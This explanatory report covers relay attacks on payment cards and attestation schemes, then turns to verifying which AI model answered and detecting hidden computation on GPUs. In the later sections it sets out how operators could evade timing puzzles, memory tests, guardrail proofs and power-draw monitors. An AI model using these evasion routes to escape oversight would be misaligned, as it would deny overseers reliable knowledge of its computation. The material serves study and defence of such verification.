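WindRelay is phone malware that relays payment cards, like the earlier NGate and SuperCard X. *Приложил карту к телефону — потерял деньги* (Antipov, 2026) credits the security company Group-IB with discovering the scheme. The fraudster used WindRelay and SpyNote, a program for controlling someone else's phone, while talking to the victim (Mascellino, 2026, *WindRelay Malware Pairs With SpyNote RAT in Live-Call Scam*). The call took 13 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Android users targeted by new WindRelay malware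 which can clone contactless cards*.

NFC attacks on Android phones rose by 188% in 2026, according to Europa Press' *Los ataques NFC crecen un 188% en 2026* (2026). *Boom di attacchi NFC nel 2026* attributes the figure to the security company Kaspersky and dates the rise to the first months of the year.

### How a payment card limits the time

Researchers showed in 2015 that contactless EMV payments were vulnerable to relay attacks, and Mastercard added a time check to its contactless protocol in 2016. *Provable-Security Model for Strong Proximity-based Attacks* (Boureanu, Chen and Ivey, 2020) describes the check, which works roughly as follows.

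1. The shop's card reader sends the card a random number and starts timing.
2. The card returns a random number of its own, together with a time bound.
3. The reader compares the round-trip time with the bound. If the exchange took too long, the reader should drop the payment.
4. The card signs the two random numbers and the time bound along with the payment data.

Each card supplies its own bound on its response time. A single bound for all cards would have to allow for the slowest one, and a relay to a faster card could use the spare time to pass messages. The signature prevents a relay from substituting a longer bound. It also exposes a relay that sends the card a guessed number before the terminal has sent the real one, much as the final signature does in Brands and Chaum's protocol.

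The check is coarser than single-bit distance bounding because the reader times whole messages over the card's ordinary radio channel, which can resolve distance only to roughly a kilometre. It is therefore better suited to catching slow relays through phones and the internet. A relay that added only a fraction of a microsecond, like the one Francillon and colleagues used on cars, would probably pass.

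### When the timekeeper is dishonest

The merchant owns the card reader and gets paid whether the card is in the shop or in another city. Boureanu and colleagues point out that a dishonest merchant therefore has a reason to accept relayed payments and might even help with the relay. The bank that issued the card could not detect this, because it receives no proof of the timing.

Drimer and Murdoch raised the same difficulty in 2007. If a customer disputes a payment, a record that the card passed the time check proves little, because somebody may have tampered with the terminal. At the time, British customers were liable for fraudulent payments made with their PIN, but they had no way to check the terminal's clock.

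A paper at the 2019 Financial Cryptography conference proposed two modified versions of Mastercard's protocol, PayBCR and PayCCR. Both add a trusted platform module, a tamper-resistant security chip, to the reader. The chip time-stamps the reader's random number and signs the result, and the reader sends this signature to the card as the challenge. When the card replies, the chip time-stamps and signs the reply too. The difference between the two time stamps closely approximates the round-trip time. The bank checks the time stamps in PayBCR, and the card checks them in PayCCR.

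A dishonest card reader cannot gain time by sending the card its challenge early, because the challenge does not exist until the chip has signed the first timestamp. The reader can delay the second timestamp, but that only makes the card seem further away.

Boureanu and colleagues turned the 2019 paper's informal security goal into a general definition, which they call validated distance bounding. One party measures the time using trusted hardware, and another checks the measurement afterwards. The reader or the card can measure, and the other device or a third party, such as a bank, can check. Boureanu and colleagues say this was the first formal model of distance bounding to allow for a dishonest timekeeper.

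"Strong relaying" is a relay attack in which the timekeeper may help the attacker. Both PayBCR and PayCCR have been proved to resist it. In "strong distance-fraud", a distant card measures its own response time and lies about it. This is impossible in either protocol because the reader measures the time.

The proofs hold only if the security chip follows the protocol and is inside the reader that is supposed to contain it. Deployment would also require changing the payment system so that banks could check the chips' certificates.

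### How far timing checks are in use

Mastercard has had its check since 2016, but the Dutch gang was still relaying cards to cash machines ten years later, so relays still work against part of the payment system. The case does not show that the check fails, because the police do not say whether the cards and machines involved used it.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of keyless car entry, lists relays among the old attacks that still need viable solutions. Apple made more progress with the feature that lets its watch unlock a Mac. According to Hollington in *Bluetooth hack compromises Teslas, digital locks, and more*, the Mac detects the watch by Bluetooth but measures its distance over Wi-Fi, a step Apple added specifically to stop relays.

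For Bluetooth and Wi-Fi in general, distance bounding is still a proposal. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* presents a design for devices that reconnect to each other automatically, and both standards bodies have acknowledged it. In trials of the software, reconnection took 80 to 125 milliseconds. This assumes that engineers can make the distance check itself fast enough.

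### Relays between AI agents

Like the criminals with the card, an operator who relays a customer's question to another model doesn't need to know a secret key or break any encryption. The customer's encrypted connection ends at the operator's server, so the operator can read the question and send it on.

Timing is less useful against this relay than against the one for car keys. For the car key with the most consistent timing, the response times of genuine replies varied by about 50 times the relay's delay. For genuine gpt-4o replies to Lin and colleagues' geography questions, response times varied by more than 600 times the delay of the forwarding steps in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance*.

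Repeating one fixed question would presumably reduce the variation. But even on the fastest of those gpt-4o replies, an operator could hide the relay's delay with hardware that ran the model just 1.2% faster than the verifier expected.

A customer who times an agent directly at least controls the clock, but one who relies on response times published by the operator or a reseller is, like the bank, trusting a measurement by a party that profits when the test passes. For card payments, PayBCR and PayCCR address this problem with a chip that signs the time.

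## Attestation and the problem of the borrowed computer

The security chip in PayBCR and PayCCR records when a card replied, but not what software the card reader was running, which matters more to a customer of an AI agent. Attestation is evidence from a computer about what software or hardware it is running. It comes closer than the protocols for cards and car keys to showing which machine did the work. The verifier either times the computer's reply or checks a signature from a chip. In both cases, a dishonest computer may be able to pass by borrowing another computer's answer.

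### Checking software against a deadline

A verifier cannot simply ask a computer for a copy of its software, because a tampered computer could send a clean copy while running something else. Software-based attestation turns the request into a timed calculation:

1. The verifier sends the device a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The device uses this number to calculate a checksum over its own memory, including the checksum program itself. A checksum is a short value that almost always changes if the data changes.
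3. The verifier has its own copy of the software, so it can work out the correct checksum. It accepts the device's answer if it is correct and arrives on time.

A tampered device can still get the checksum right by keeping a clean copy of the parts it altered and reading from the copy when the calculation reaches them. But it cannot predict when that will happen, so it has to check every read, and the extra work makes its answer late.

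SWATT (2004), a scheme for small embedded devices, works this way. It reads the device's entire memory in an unpredictable order. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) note in *SAGE* that this takes far too long on a device with a large memory.

*Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) made the method practical for an ordinary PC by having the checksum cover only a small verification program. Once that program passes, it measures the software the verifier wants to check and starts it with interrupts switched off, so that nothing else can take control. The researchers used it to build a detector for rootkits, malicious programs that hide inside the operating system. The detector found every publicly known rootkit for the version of Linux they tested.

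The calculation has to run long enough for tampering to show. Seshadri and colleagues gave the cheat every advantage, including a network connection with no delay at all, and calculated the number of loops needed as

n > c × a / o.

Here c is the processor's speed, 2.8 billion cycles per second. The cheat's head start, a, is 0.2516 milliseconds, nearly all of it network delay. The extra work per loop, o, is 0.6 cycles for the least demanding form of tampering they could find. The formula gives about 1.17 million loops. They rounded this up to 1.25 million and doubled it to allow for variations in network delay. At 2.5 million loops, the calculation takes about 49 milliseconds, and tampering adds about 0.54 milliseconds, or 1.1%.

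The researchers ran the test every two minutes for two hours at each of two places on a local network. No tampered reply arrived in time. At one of the places, 5 of 60 honest replies were late, which the researchers blamed on a poor estimate of the network delay.

A weakness in the design is that the checksum program has to be the fastest possible. If someone finds a faster version, a cheat can use the time saved to tamper. Seshadri and colleagues could not prove that theirs was the fastest, and they found places in it where extra instructions added no time.

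### Attesting a graphics processor

Most large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once. Ivanov and colleagues adapted the method to one of them, Nvidia's A100, in a system called SAGE. The verifier is a program on the same computer as the GPU. It runs in an enclave, a protected area of the computer's Intel processor that even the owner should not be able to tamper with. The verifier sends a separate challenge to each of the GPU's 108 multiprocessors, and the checksum program keeps them all busy so that no other program can run without slowing it down.

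Nvidia publishes little about the A100's native instructions, so Ivanov and colleagues had to work out the format themselves. Their hand-built version was about 230% faster than the one Nvidia's software produced, taking 0.4941 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. They set the time bound 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, and estimated that about 0.5% of honest runs would exceed it and have to start again.

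To simulate tampering, they took a loop of 428 instructions and added one that does nothing. The average time rose to 0.4977 seconds and the reported minimum was 0.4966 seconds, so the tampered program exceeded the bound by at least 0.2 milliseconds. The margin is very thin, but the tampering was about as slight as it could be.

However, this version leaves out one of SAGE's defences. A cheat might run an altered program in one part of memory while calculating the checksum over a clean copy in another. To prevent this, the full design uses self-modifying code, which rewrites some of its own instructions as it runs. The table compares three versions, and its last column shows how long an AMD server took to work out the correct answer.

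| Version | Time on the GPU | Share of peak speed | Time to work out the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-modifying code | 0.494 s | 99% | 21.6 s |
| Self-modifying code | 0.131 s | 75% | 10.0 s |
| Self-modifying code with an extra inner loop | 12.4 s | 100% | 497 s |

The middle version leaves a quarter of the GPU's capacity free for a cheat to use. The last version fixes this, but the verifier needs over eight minutes to check one answer, or 39 minutes on the Intel server tested. Ivanov and colleagues consider this impractical, but think Nvidia could solve the problem with a small hardware change. They also call SAGE "already practical today", which goes further than their results support, because no version they tested combined all the defences with the 0.2-millisecond margin.

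They also put the chance that a run never reads a given memory location at 0.082 and call it negligible, but their formula gives about 0.15. At either rate, a single run would miss some small changes. Repeating the test five times reduces the chance of missing the same location every time to below 1 in 10,000, even at 0.15.

After the GPU passes the check, it and the verifier establish a secret key, using the checksum as a short-lived password that only the genuine program could have computed in time. The GPU then accepts only commands authenticated with that key, so the check runs only once and the verifier no longer needs to time the GPU's responses. A large matrix multiplication took 215 million clock cycles with or without SAGE, and the check beforehand took 757 million.

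### The proxy attack

In a proxy attack, the device passes the challenge to a faster computer and returns that computer's answer. The checksum is correct, and the faster computer makes up for the time lost on the network.

In the Pioneer test, an extra trip across the local network would have taken at most 0.25 milliseconds, so a computer only about 0.5% faster than the device being tested could have made up the time. Seshadri and colleagues knew this and excluded the attack by assuming that the device could communicate only with the verifier during the test, for example through a direct cable. They also assumed that the verifier knew the device's exact hardware and that nobody had sped it up.

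SAGE runs the verifier on the same machine as the GPU, so a message between them takes only about 500 nanoseconds. If the machine has several GPUs, the verifier checks the fastest one first, so that this GPU cannot secretly help a slower one. For a GPU on another machine, Ivanov and colleagues suggest reducing the number of loops until the tolerance in the time bound is smaller than the network delay.

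Their published settings do not achieve this. An honest run finishes 2.3 milliseconds before the bound on average, so an identical A100 with a network round trip of one millisecond would usually pass. If the round trip were 20 milliseconds, the other GPU would have to finish in about 3.6% less time to pass. Running fewer loops would reduce the tolerance, but also the delay caused by tampering, which averaged only 3.6 milliseconds over 100,000 loops. Ivanov and colleagues do not report testing any setting that makes the calculation both long enough to expose tampering, as Pioneer requires, and short enough to expose a proxy, as SAGE requires.

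A customer on the internet is in a much worse position than either verifier, because the customer cannot cut off the operator's other connections and usually does not know what hardware the operator has. Sadeghi, Schulz and Wachsmann (2011), in *Lightweight Remote Attestation using Physical Functions*, describe software attestation as "generally vulnerable to network and collusion attacks". They propose tying the checksum to a circuit whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing differences in the chip, so that another computer cannot produce the correct checksum.

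### The dispute over software-based attestation

Some attacks need no second computer. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) demonstrated two general ones on commercially available sensors. One used a rootkit assembled from fragments of the legitimate program, which left very little new code for the checksum to detect. The other compressed the legitimate program to make room for a malicious one, which defeats schemes that rely on the memory being full. They also broke SWATT and a related family of schemes called ICE, and argued that these would be hard to repair.

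Perrig and van Doorn, who helped design SWATT, published a refutation in 2010. Even if they are right about the particular attacks, the broader objection is hard to answer. The security of these schemes depends on nobody finding a faster method, and a designer can show only that nobody has found one yet.

Two of the critics later worked on an alternative, SMART. El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues wrote that software-based techniques "lack concrete security guarantees", while full security processors cost too much for cheap devices. Their design adds only a little hardware to protect a secret key and the program that uses it. The timed approach is still useful for old equipment that nobody can modify. Surminski's dissertation presents RealSWATT, a software-based scheme for devices such as industrial controllers that must keep to a strict schedule during the check.

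### A signing key inside the chip

Hardware attestation replaces the deadline with a digital signature. The manufacturer builds a signing key into the chip, and the computer's owner should not be able to read or copy it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, explain how this can link an answer to the program that produced it:

1. The operator loads a published program into an enclave, and the hardware records a hash of the program, called the measurement.
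2. The program receives a question and produces an answer.
3. The hardware signs a document containing the measurement and a hash of the question and answer.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's or cloud company's certificate. It then calculates both hashes for itself and compares them with the ones in the document.

If even one character of the program or the answer were changed, the hashes would no longer match. The verifier can do all this days later and from any distance, because no step depends on how quickly the document arrives.

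The signature can be trusted only if the key stays secret, and Ivanov and colleagues point out that attackers have extracted such keys before. Attestation also depends on what the hardware measures. In 2005, Seshadri and colleagues noted that the security chips in PCs recorded a program when it was loaded, so they would miss an attacker who took over the program afterwards. An enclave makes a takeover harder, but it cannot correct a flaw in the measured program.

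### The cuckoo attack and proximity checks

A valid signature shows that a genuine chip somewhere is running the approved software, but not which computer contains that chip. In 2008, Parno described an attack that exploits this and called it the cuckoo attack. Malicious software on the user's computer forwards the verifier's challenge to a second computer, which belongs to the attacker but has a genuine chip and the approved software. The second computer returns a valid signed report, and the malicious software presents it as coming from the user's computer. The user then trusts the infected computer with passwords and other secrets.

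This is the mafia fraud again, with the second computer's chip in place of the diner's bank card. In *Trust Extension as a Mechanism for Secure Code Execution on Commodity Computers*, Parno considers a person checking the computer on their desk, and proposes that users carry a small trusted device to find out what code a computer is running. Unless the device already has a record of which key belongs to that computer, it cannot tell whether a genuine report came from that computer or another one.

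Dhar, Puddu and colleagues designed ProximiTEE to solve this problem for Intel's enclaves. The user attaches a small trusted device to the computer, and the device sends the enclave challenges and times its replies. An enclave in another computer could answer only over a network, so its replies would arrive late. Prompt replies therefore show that the software identified by the signature is running on the computer the device is attached to. The device repeats the check at intervals, so the enclave is no longer trusted once the device is unplugged.

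ProximiTEE's timing is easier than SAGE's because the enclave has very little to calculate. A borrowed computer therefore gains almost nothing from being faster, just as in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol for contactless cards. But someone trustworthy has to attach the device to the right computer, and a remote agent's customer can't do that.

The cuckoo attack is dangerous when the user is about to rely on one particular computer. A customer who only wants an answer from a particular model may not need to know which computer produced it. They can accept the answer from any genuine machine, as long as the signature covers the question, the answer and the program that ran the model. The machine's location still matters if the question is confidential, or if the attacker has physical access to the machine and can try to extract its key.

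SAGE has the same gap. A distant customer has to use Intel's hardware attestation to check the enclave that holds the clock, and Ivanov and colleagues leave attacks on that hardware out of their analysis. If the enclave were in the wrong computer, its timing could be accurate and the customer would still learn nothing about the GPU they are paying for.

### Notarised connections to a model company

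Many agents send their questions to a model company's server, so the enclave would have to be on that company's machines. VET, a system by Grigor and colleagues, can check such agents without changing anything at the model company. It uses a notary, an independent computer that takes part in the encrypted connection but cannot read it.

1. The operator's server and the notary jointly open a connection to the model company's server. Neither can complete it alone.
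2. The operator's server sends the question and receives the answer as usual.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the encrypted record of the exchange.
4. The operator gives the customer the signature and the relevant parts of the record, leaving out secrets such as passwords.

The operator also publishes an identity document for the agent, which lists the model, the server's address, the notary's public key, and hashes of the code that writes the requests and reads the replies. The customer can check that each request had the declared form and that the agent's answer matches the server's reply.

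A valid proof shows that the server at a named address gave this reply to this request. The customer does not have to trust the operator, but does have to trust the notary and the company behind the server. If the model company quietly answered with a cheaper model, the proof would still be valid. If the operator bought access through a reseller, the proof would identify the reseller's server and leave open what lay behind it. (Statistical tests of the answers are one way to investigate that.)

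VET also cannot show that an answer is fresh. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could reuse an old proof, withhold results, or choose which genuine results to reveal. An operator who ran the agent ten times and published only the answer he liked would have a valid proof for it.

Grigor and colleagues say that notarising typically takes less than three times as long as a direct call. They also tested an alternative with less overhead, which forwards the exchange through an enclave. The table gives average response times in seconds for short messages.

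| Model | Direct call | Through an enclave | Notarised, 1st message | Notarised, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |

The first message took at most 1.8 times as long as a direct call. By the 32nd, four of the five models took more than three times as long, and the smallest model took 7.9 times as long. The delay grows because each request repeats the whole conversation, which the notary has to process. The size of the model makes little difference to the delay. The "under three times" figure is a fair average for a whole conversation with Claude Haiku 4.5, where 32 messages took 136 seconds, or about 2.4 times a direct call per message. Grigor and colleagues suggest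 summarising older parts of a long conversation to keep the delay down.

Forwarding through an enclave added at most 18%, but the enclave has to handle the text unencrypted. In a demonstration agent that traded cryptocurrency, Grigor and colleagues used an enclave for public price data and a notary for the model calls, which contained confidential instructions. A trading decision took 5.8 seconds with the notary and 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through an enclave.

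### Proof that a safety filter ran

An operator may also advertise a safety guardrail, a program that checks an agent's questions, actions or answers against a set of rules. Customers usually have no way to tell whether it is switched on. Jin and colleagues run the guardrail inside an enclave on Amazon's cloud service and route every message to and from the agent through it. The enclave then signs the document described above. They call this method proof-of-guardrail.

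The proof shows that a particular published guardrail ran on a particular question and answer. The agent is deliberately kept hidden and left out of the measurement, because the operator may want to keep its design secret. The customer has to trust Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing key. The customer also has to trust that the program has no flaw that would let the agent bypass the guardrail, for instance by running its own commands inside the enclave.

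In the test, the agent used GPT-5.1 through the model company's ordinary service, so the model ran outside the enclave. The published program can check the identity of the server it contacts, which gives the customer evidence similar to that from a notarised connection. In both cases, the model company could still have substituted another model.

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of cheating: changing the guardrail's code, altering the signed document, and changing the answer afterwards. The verifier detected all 210 attempts. The system added about 34% to response times on average, but only about 0.1 seconds of that came from producing the signature, which the customer could check in 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much to rent, though still only about 19 cents an hour.

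Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the result as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest operator can also study it and design an agent whose harmful answers get past it.

### Keys that identify an agent

Keys held in hardware can also identify the agent to the services it uses. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes giving each agent a separate key for every service, stored where neither the model nor other programs can copy it. A named person would sign a statement of what the agent may do and approve each risky action. Ganesan has not yet built a full version.

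The design is meant to protect an honest developer from stolen passwords and malicious instructions. It assumes that nobody with administrator access to the developer's computer is an attacker, so it does not cover a dishonest operator. A service would learn that the agent's key had authorised an action and who had approved the agent's powers. At the highest of Ganesan's four levels of assurance, the service would also receive a measurement of the software around the model, but it would not receive one from an ordinary laptop.

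### Proving the model's calculation

Notaries and guardrails leave the model company's own work unchecked. In principle, the company could attach a mathematical proof that it had run the named model correctly, so the customer would not have to trust anyone's hardware. But these proofs are slow to produce. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that one leading system takes around 15 minutes to prove a single answer from a model with up to 13 billion parameters.

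They propose checking a small random sample of the calculation instead. A neural network is made up of layers of simple units, each of which calculates its value from units in the layer before:

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij × a_i).

Here a_j is the value of unit j, each a_i is the value of a unit that feeds into it, w_ij is the weight of that connection, and φ is a fixed function. The company first commits to the values of all the units, so it cannot change them later. The customer picks a unit in the final layer at random and checks its value with the formula. The customer then picks one of the units that feed into it, checks that unit, and repeats this step back to the original question.

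Following a complete path matters because two models may differ noticeably only in their later layers. A check of one randomly chosen unit could easily fall in an early layer and miss the substitution.

This reduces the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. In Anchuri and colleagues' experiments with an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, the test caught every substitute that behaved very differently from the named model. Attempts to forge the intermediate values also failed. But their main guarantee covers only substitutes whose behaviour differs substantially, so a slightly altered version of the named model might pass. The company must also take part in the test and reveal some of the model's internal values, which the owner of a secret model may refuse to do.

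## Timed puzzles that reveal other work on a GPU

SAGE tests a GPU once and then relies on the verified program to reject unauthorised commands. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) ask whether a verifier could instead keep testing a GPU with timed puzzles while it works. If the GPU were secretly doing other work, its answers should arrive late.

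Monfared and colleagues are concerned with AI governance, where a government might want to know, for example, whether a data centre is training an undeclared model. GPUs count their own activity, but whoever controls the computer can reset or forge the counts. The researchers therefore assume, in their hardest case, that the verifier can trust neither the computer nor the GPU. They offer their measurements as indicators of use, not as a finished protocol.

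### Why a busy GPU answers late

Programs running on the same GPU share several of its parts. General-purpose cores do ordinary arithmetic. Tensor cores multiply matrices (grids of numbers), an operation that makes up over 90% of the arithmetic in a large language model. Both kinds of core read from a fast memory beside the processor. The GPU can also use the computer's main memory, but through a much slower link.

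Two programs that need the same part of a GPU have to share it, so each takes longer. A verifier who knows how long a puzzle takes on an idle GPU can treat a slow answer as a sign of other work. Each of the four tests heavily uses a different part of the GPU.

### Three puzzles for the processor

In a hash puzzle, the verifier sends the GPU a random number. The GPU has to guess inputs until one, combined with that number, produces a hash below a set target. Monfared and colleagues chose Argon2, a hash function that needs a lot of memory for each guess, which puts processors without much fast memory at a disadvantage.

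If the GPU makes R guesses a second and each has a chance p of success, it takes 1/(Rp) seconds on average to find an answer. Individual times vary widely, because a GPU that has searched for a minute without success is no closer to an answer than when it started. With an average of 10 seconds, about 5% of honest answers would take more than 30 seconds.

In a **sequential delay function**, the GPU squares a number, divides the result by a fixed number N, keeps the remainder, and repeats this many times. Starting from 2 with N = 77, the results are 4, 16, 25 and 9. Each step needs the previous result, so a thousand cores cannot finish one chain sooner than a single core. Anyone who knew the prime factors of N could skip ahead, so a real N has to be too large to factor. The GPU also returns a short proof that lets the verifier check the result without repeating every step. One chain would leave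 most of the GPU idle, so the test runs a few hundred at once.

**Matrix multiplication.** The GPU derives two matrices from a random seed, multiplies them and hashes the product. It repeats this with new matrices until a hash falls below the target. Solution times are as random as those for hash puzzles, but the work runs on the tensor cores.

In the tests, each matrix had 32,768 rows and columns, so one multiplication took about 70 trillion operations. The verifier can check the product C = AB with far less computation by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. A wrong product passes one such check at most half the time. The published settings use five checks, so a wrong product passes them all at most 1 time in 32. Together the five checks take about 32 billion operations, but the verifier needs the whole product to run them. At four bytes per number, the product is about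 4.3 GB, which takes over three seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second.

### The decision rule

The three puzzles share one procedure:

1. The verifier sends a fresh set of puzzles and starts a timer.
2. The GPU solves them and returns its answer.
3. The verifier checks the answer and subtracts an allowance for network delay from the time.
4. After several rounds, the verifier accepts the GPU if

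average round time ≤ 1/λ_min.

Here λ_min is the lowest acceptable number of rounds per second. If the GPU must complete at least one round every two seconds, λ_min is 0.5 and the average must not exceed two seconds. The published procedure leaves wrong answers out of the average and does not count them against the operator.

Solving times for the hash and matrix puzzles depend heavily on luck, so over 20 rounds a GPU working at exactly the minimum rate would fail this rule about 47% of the time. Monfared and colleagues give a more careful version for hash puzzles, in which the verifier sets the failure rate for such a GPU between 1% and 10%. At 5%, the limit for 20 puzzles is about 39% above the expected total time.

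That makes small amounts of hidden computation hard to detect. A GPU that otherwise ran at the minimum rate would still pass about 7% of the time if hidden work cut its speed by half, and about 87% of the time if hidden work cut its speed by a tenth. More puzzles would reduce the uncertainty but take more of the GPU's time.

### The puzzles on real GPUs

Monfared and colleagues tested the hash puzzles and sequential delays on a T4, a small, older data-centre GPU. They first solved 1,000 hash puzzles on it to confirm that the times followed the expected pattern. They then compared the GPU with no language model running, with TinyLlama running (about 2 GB of its memory), and with Qwen2.5-7B running (about 9 GB). TinyLlama delayed the answers moderately, and Qwen2.5-7B delayed them more.

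The sequential delays varied much less from run to run. They also changed when the GPU was doing other work, by an amount that depended on whether the language model mainly used the general-purpose cores or the tensor cores. The matrix puzzles, which the researchers ran on the more powerful H100, slowed most when run alongside models that used the tensor cores heavily.

Other work on a GPU delays the puzzles, so the basic idea works. Monfared and colleagues do not calculate the smallest hidden job each puzzle would detect.

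### The memory test

The fourth test asks whether particular data is still in the GPU's fast memory:

1. The verifier has the operator fill a large part of the fast memory with random data, which the operator cannot compress.
2. After a random wait of up to two minutes, the verifier sends a fresh random number.
3. The GPU combines this number with the stored data and hashes the result, reading the data in an unpredictable order.
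4. The verifier checks the hash and the response time.

If hidden work has pushed some of the data into main memory, the GPU has to fetch it over the slow link. The extra delay is roughly the amount of data divided by the link's speed. At 50 GB per second, for instance, fetching 20 GB would add 0.4 seconds.

Monfared and colleagues stored 60 GB of random data on an H100 and ran 550 trials. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in main memory instead of on the GPU. They then ran language models alongside the test. Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, needed so much memory that it forced out part of the random data, and the test's answers came visibly later than with smaller models.

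The difference was still clear when the challenges travelled over Google Cloud's standard network, although the paper does not report the distance or the jitter. A gap of 350 milliseconds leaves room for far more jitter than SAGE's margin of 0.2 milliseconds. The test also still worked when the GPU shortened its response times by reading through the data just before a challenge.

The choice of 60 GB limits what the test can detect. An H100 typically has 80 GB of fast memory, so a GPU running a hidden model that fits in the remaining 20 GB would pass. The 60 GB is also unavailable for declared work, so a GPU running Qwen2.5-72B would fail even if the operator had declared that model.

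### What the tests cost

Monfared and colleagues compared the costs over ten minutes while language models were running.

| Test | Part of the GPU under pressure | Effect on power | Effect on the model's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzles | General cores and fast memory | Substantial | Noticeable |
| Sequential delays | General cores | Substantial | Noticeable |
| Matrix multiplication | Tensor cores | Substantial | Competes for the same cores |
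| Memory test | Fast memory | Negligible | Negligible |

The three puzzles run continuously, so they constantly compete with honest work, and they need memory of their own. The memory test runs about once a minute on average and uses little power between runs, but its data always stays in the fast memory. Its effect on speed would therefore stay small only while the declared model fit in the remaining fast memory.

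### Errors, borrowed GPUs and ordinary load

Monfared and colleagues do not give false-positive or false-negative rates and leave formal thresholds to future work. The 550 memory trials cannot supply these rates. Even if all 550 had been honest and none had failed, the true rate of false positives could still be about 0.5%. At one challenge a minute, that would be about eight false positives a day for every GPU.

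The tests are also vulnerable to a form of the proxy attack, in which another machine answers the puzzle. To make this harder, Monfared and colleagues suggest using the tiny rounding errors in a GPU's arithmetic, which differ between GPU models. The GPU mixes a record of its own errors into the stored data, so a different model should produce a wrong or late answer. But two H100s make the same errors, and Monfared and colleagues accept that an operator could pass the puzzles to an identical GPU. A spare H100 could therefore answer them while the first one did the hidden work.

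*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a way to recognise an individual chip, using a probe that measures how long each part of the GPU takes to reach different regions of memory. The pattern of timings barely changed during six hours at full load, and it separated two GPUs with 100% accuracy. The two GPUs were different products, so the experiment does not show that the pattern can separate two H100s. The paper relies on earlier research for that claim, and acknowledges that a host can refuse to run the probe.

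A slow answer to a puzzle is also ambiguous, because a GPU running only the declared model can be busy serving many customers. The puzzles measure load but don't show which model is causing it. For example, they would not expose hidden reasoning tokens, because the declared model produces those as part of its ordinary work.

The verifier has to know the type of GPU, have reference timings for it, and rely on the operator to run the puzzles. A customer who only reads the agent's text has neither this information nor a way to get the puzzles run. An operator who buys answers from a model company cannot run the puzzles on the right GPUs either. Even for a verifier with access, Monfared and colleagues say that their measurements are not cryptographic proof that a GPU did the correct work.

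### Filling the rest of the memory

One way to deal with the unused 20 GB is to fill it. Protocols for proving that a device has erased its memory do this by having the device fill its memory with data chosen by the verifier and then produce randomly selected pieces of it. Gil Pons's protocol and the one in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) both use distance bounding to keep distant machines from helping.

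The engineering company Amodo Design has tried this method on AI hardware. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey explains that each stored value is a hash of earlier ones, so a cheat could try to delete a value and recalculate it on demand. The time limit prevents this because rebuilding a missing value takes at least 65,536 hashes, or about 1.6 milliseconds, and Amodo's processor could calculate only about 40,900 in the one millisecond allowed.

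Amodo estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes, and that wiping the disks as well could take over 24 hours. Less than 1 GiB should remain unwiped. Wiping is a much stricter test than storing 60 GB, but the machine has to stop its normal work. A one-millisecond time limit also requires a verifier in or near the data centre.

*notes on software based compute usage verification* (December 2025) considers how to fill a GPU's spare memory while it runs one permitted model. The author calls the simplest version "very brittle" and has not established whether it would work on an H100, or whether it would stop an operator from moving data to the disk or the main processor. The author also doubts that anyone needs the method, since American and Chinese technicians could set up the permitted model together in a shared data centre.

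### Measuring from outside the GPU

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) object that the puzzles of Monfared and colleagues run on the operator's untrusted hardware. A power meter on the supply cable avoids this problem, but measuring total power only weakly limits how much computation an operator can hide. The energy needed for a calculation depends on the numbers, their format and the processor's settings, all of which the operator controls.

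In the worst case for Nvidia's A100, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do in the declared number format. The ratio can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster format. A schedule designed to keep energy use unchanged could hide at least 0.41 times that capacity. When the verifier could also rerun the declared work and impose several other restrictions, the limit fell to 0.059, or about 6% of that capacity.

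The pattern of the current is more informative than the total. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought it would be difficult to classify a chip's activity from measurements such as power if a state were determined to prevent this, but more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. They also suggested recording the signature of permitted work and looking for departures from it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this with a sensor clamped to the power supply of an H200.

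The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training, although it had been given no examples of training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training took turns with declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) had noted in April that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use, so this result is a useful advance on earlier studies and on the puzzles. But if every GPU raised false alarms at this rate, a data centre with 1,000 GPUs would produce about 2,700 a day.

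The experiment used one GPU and a small model with 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted to the detector. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28-minute recording that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed every period of one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong.

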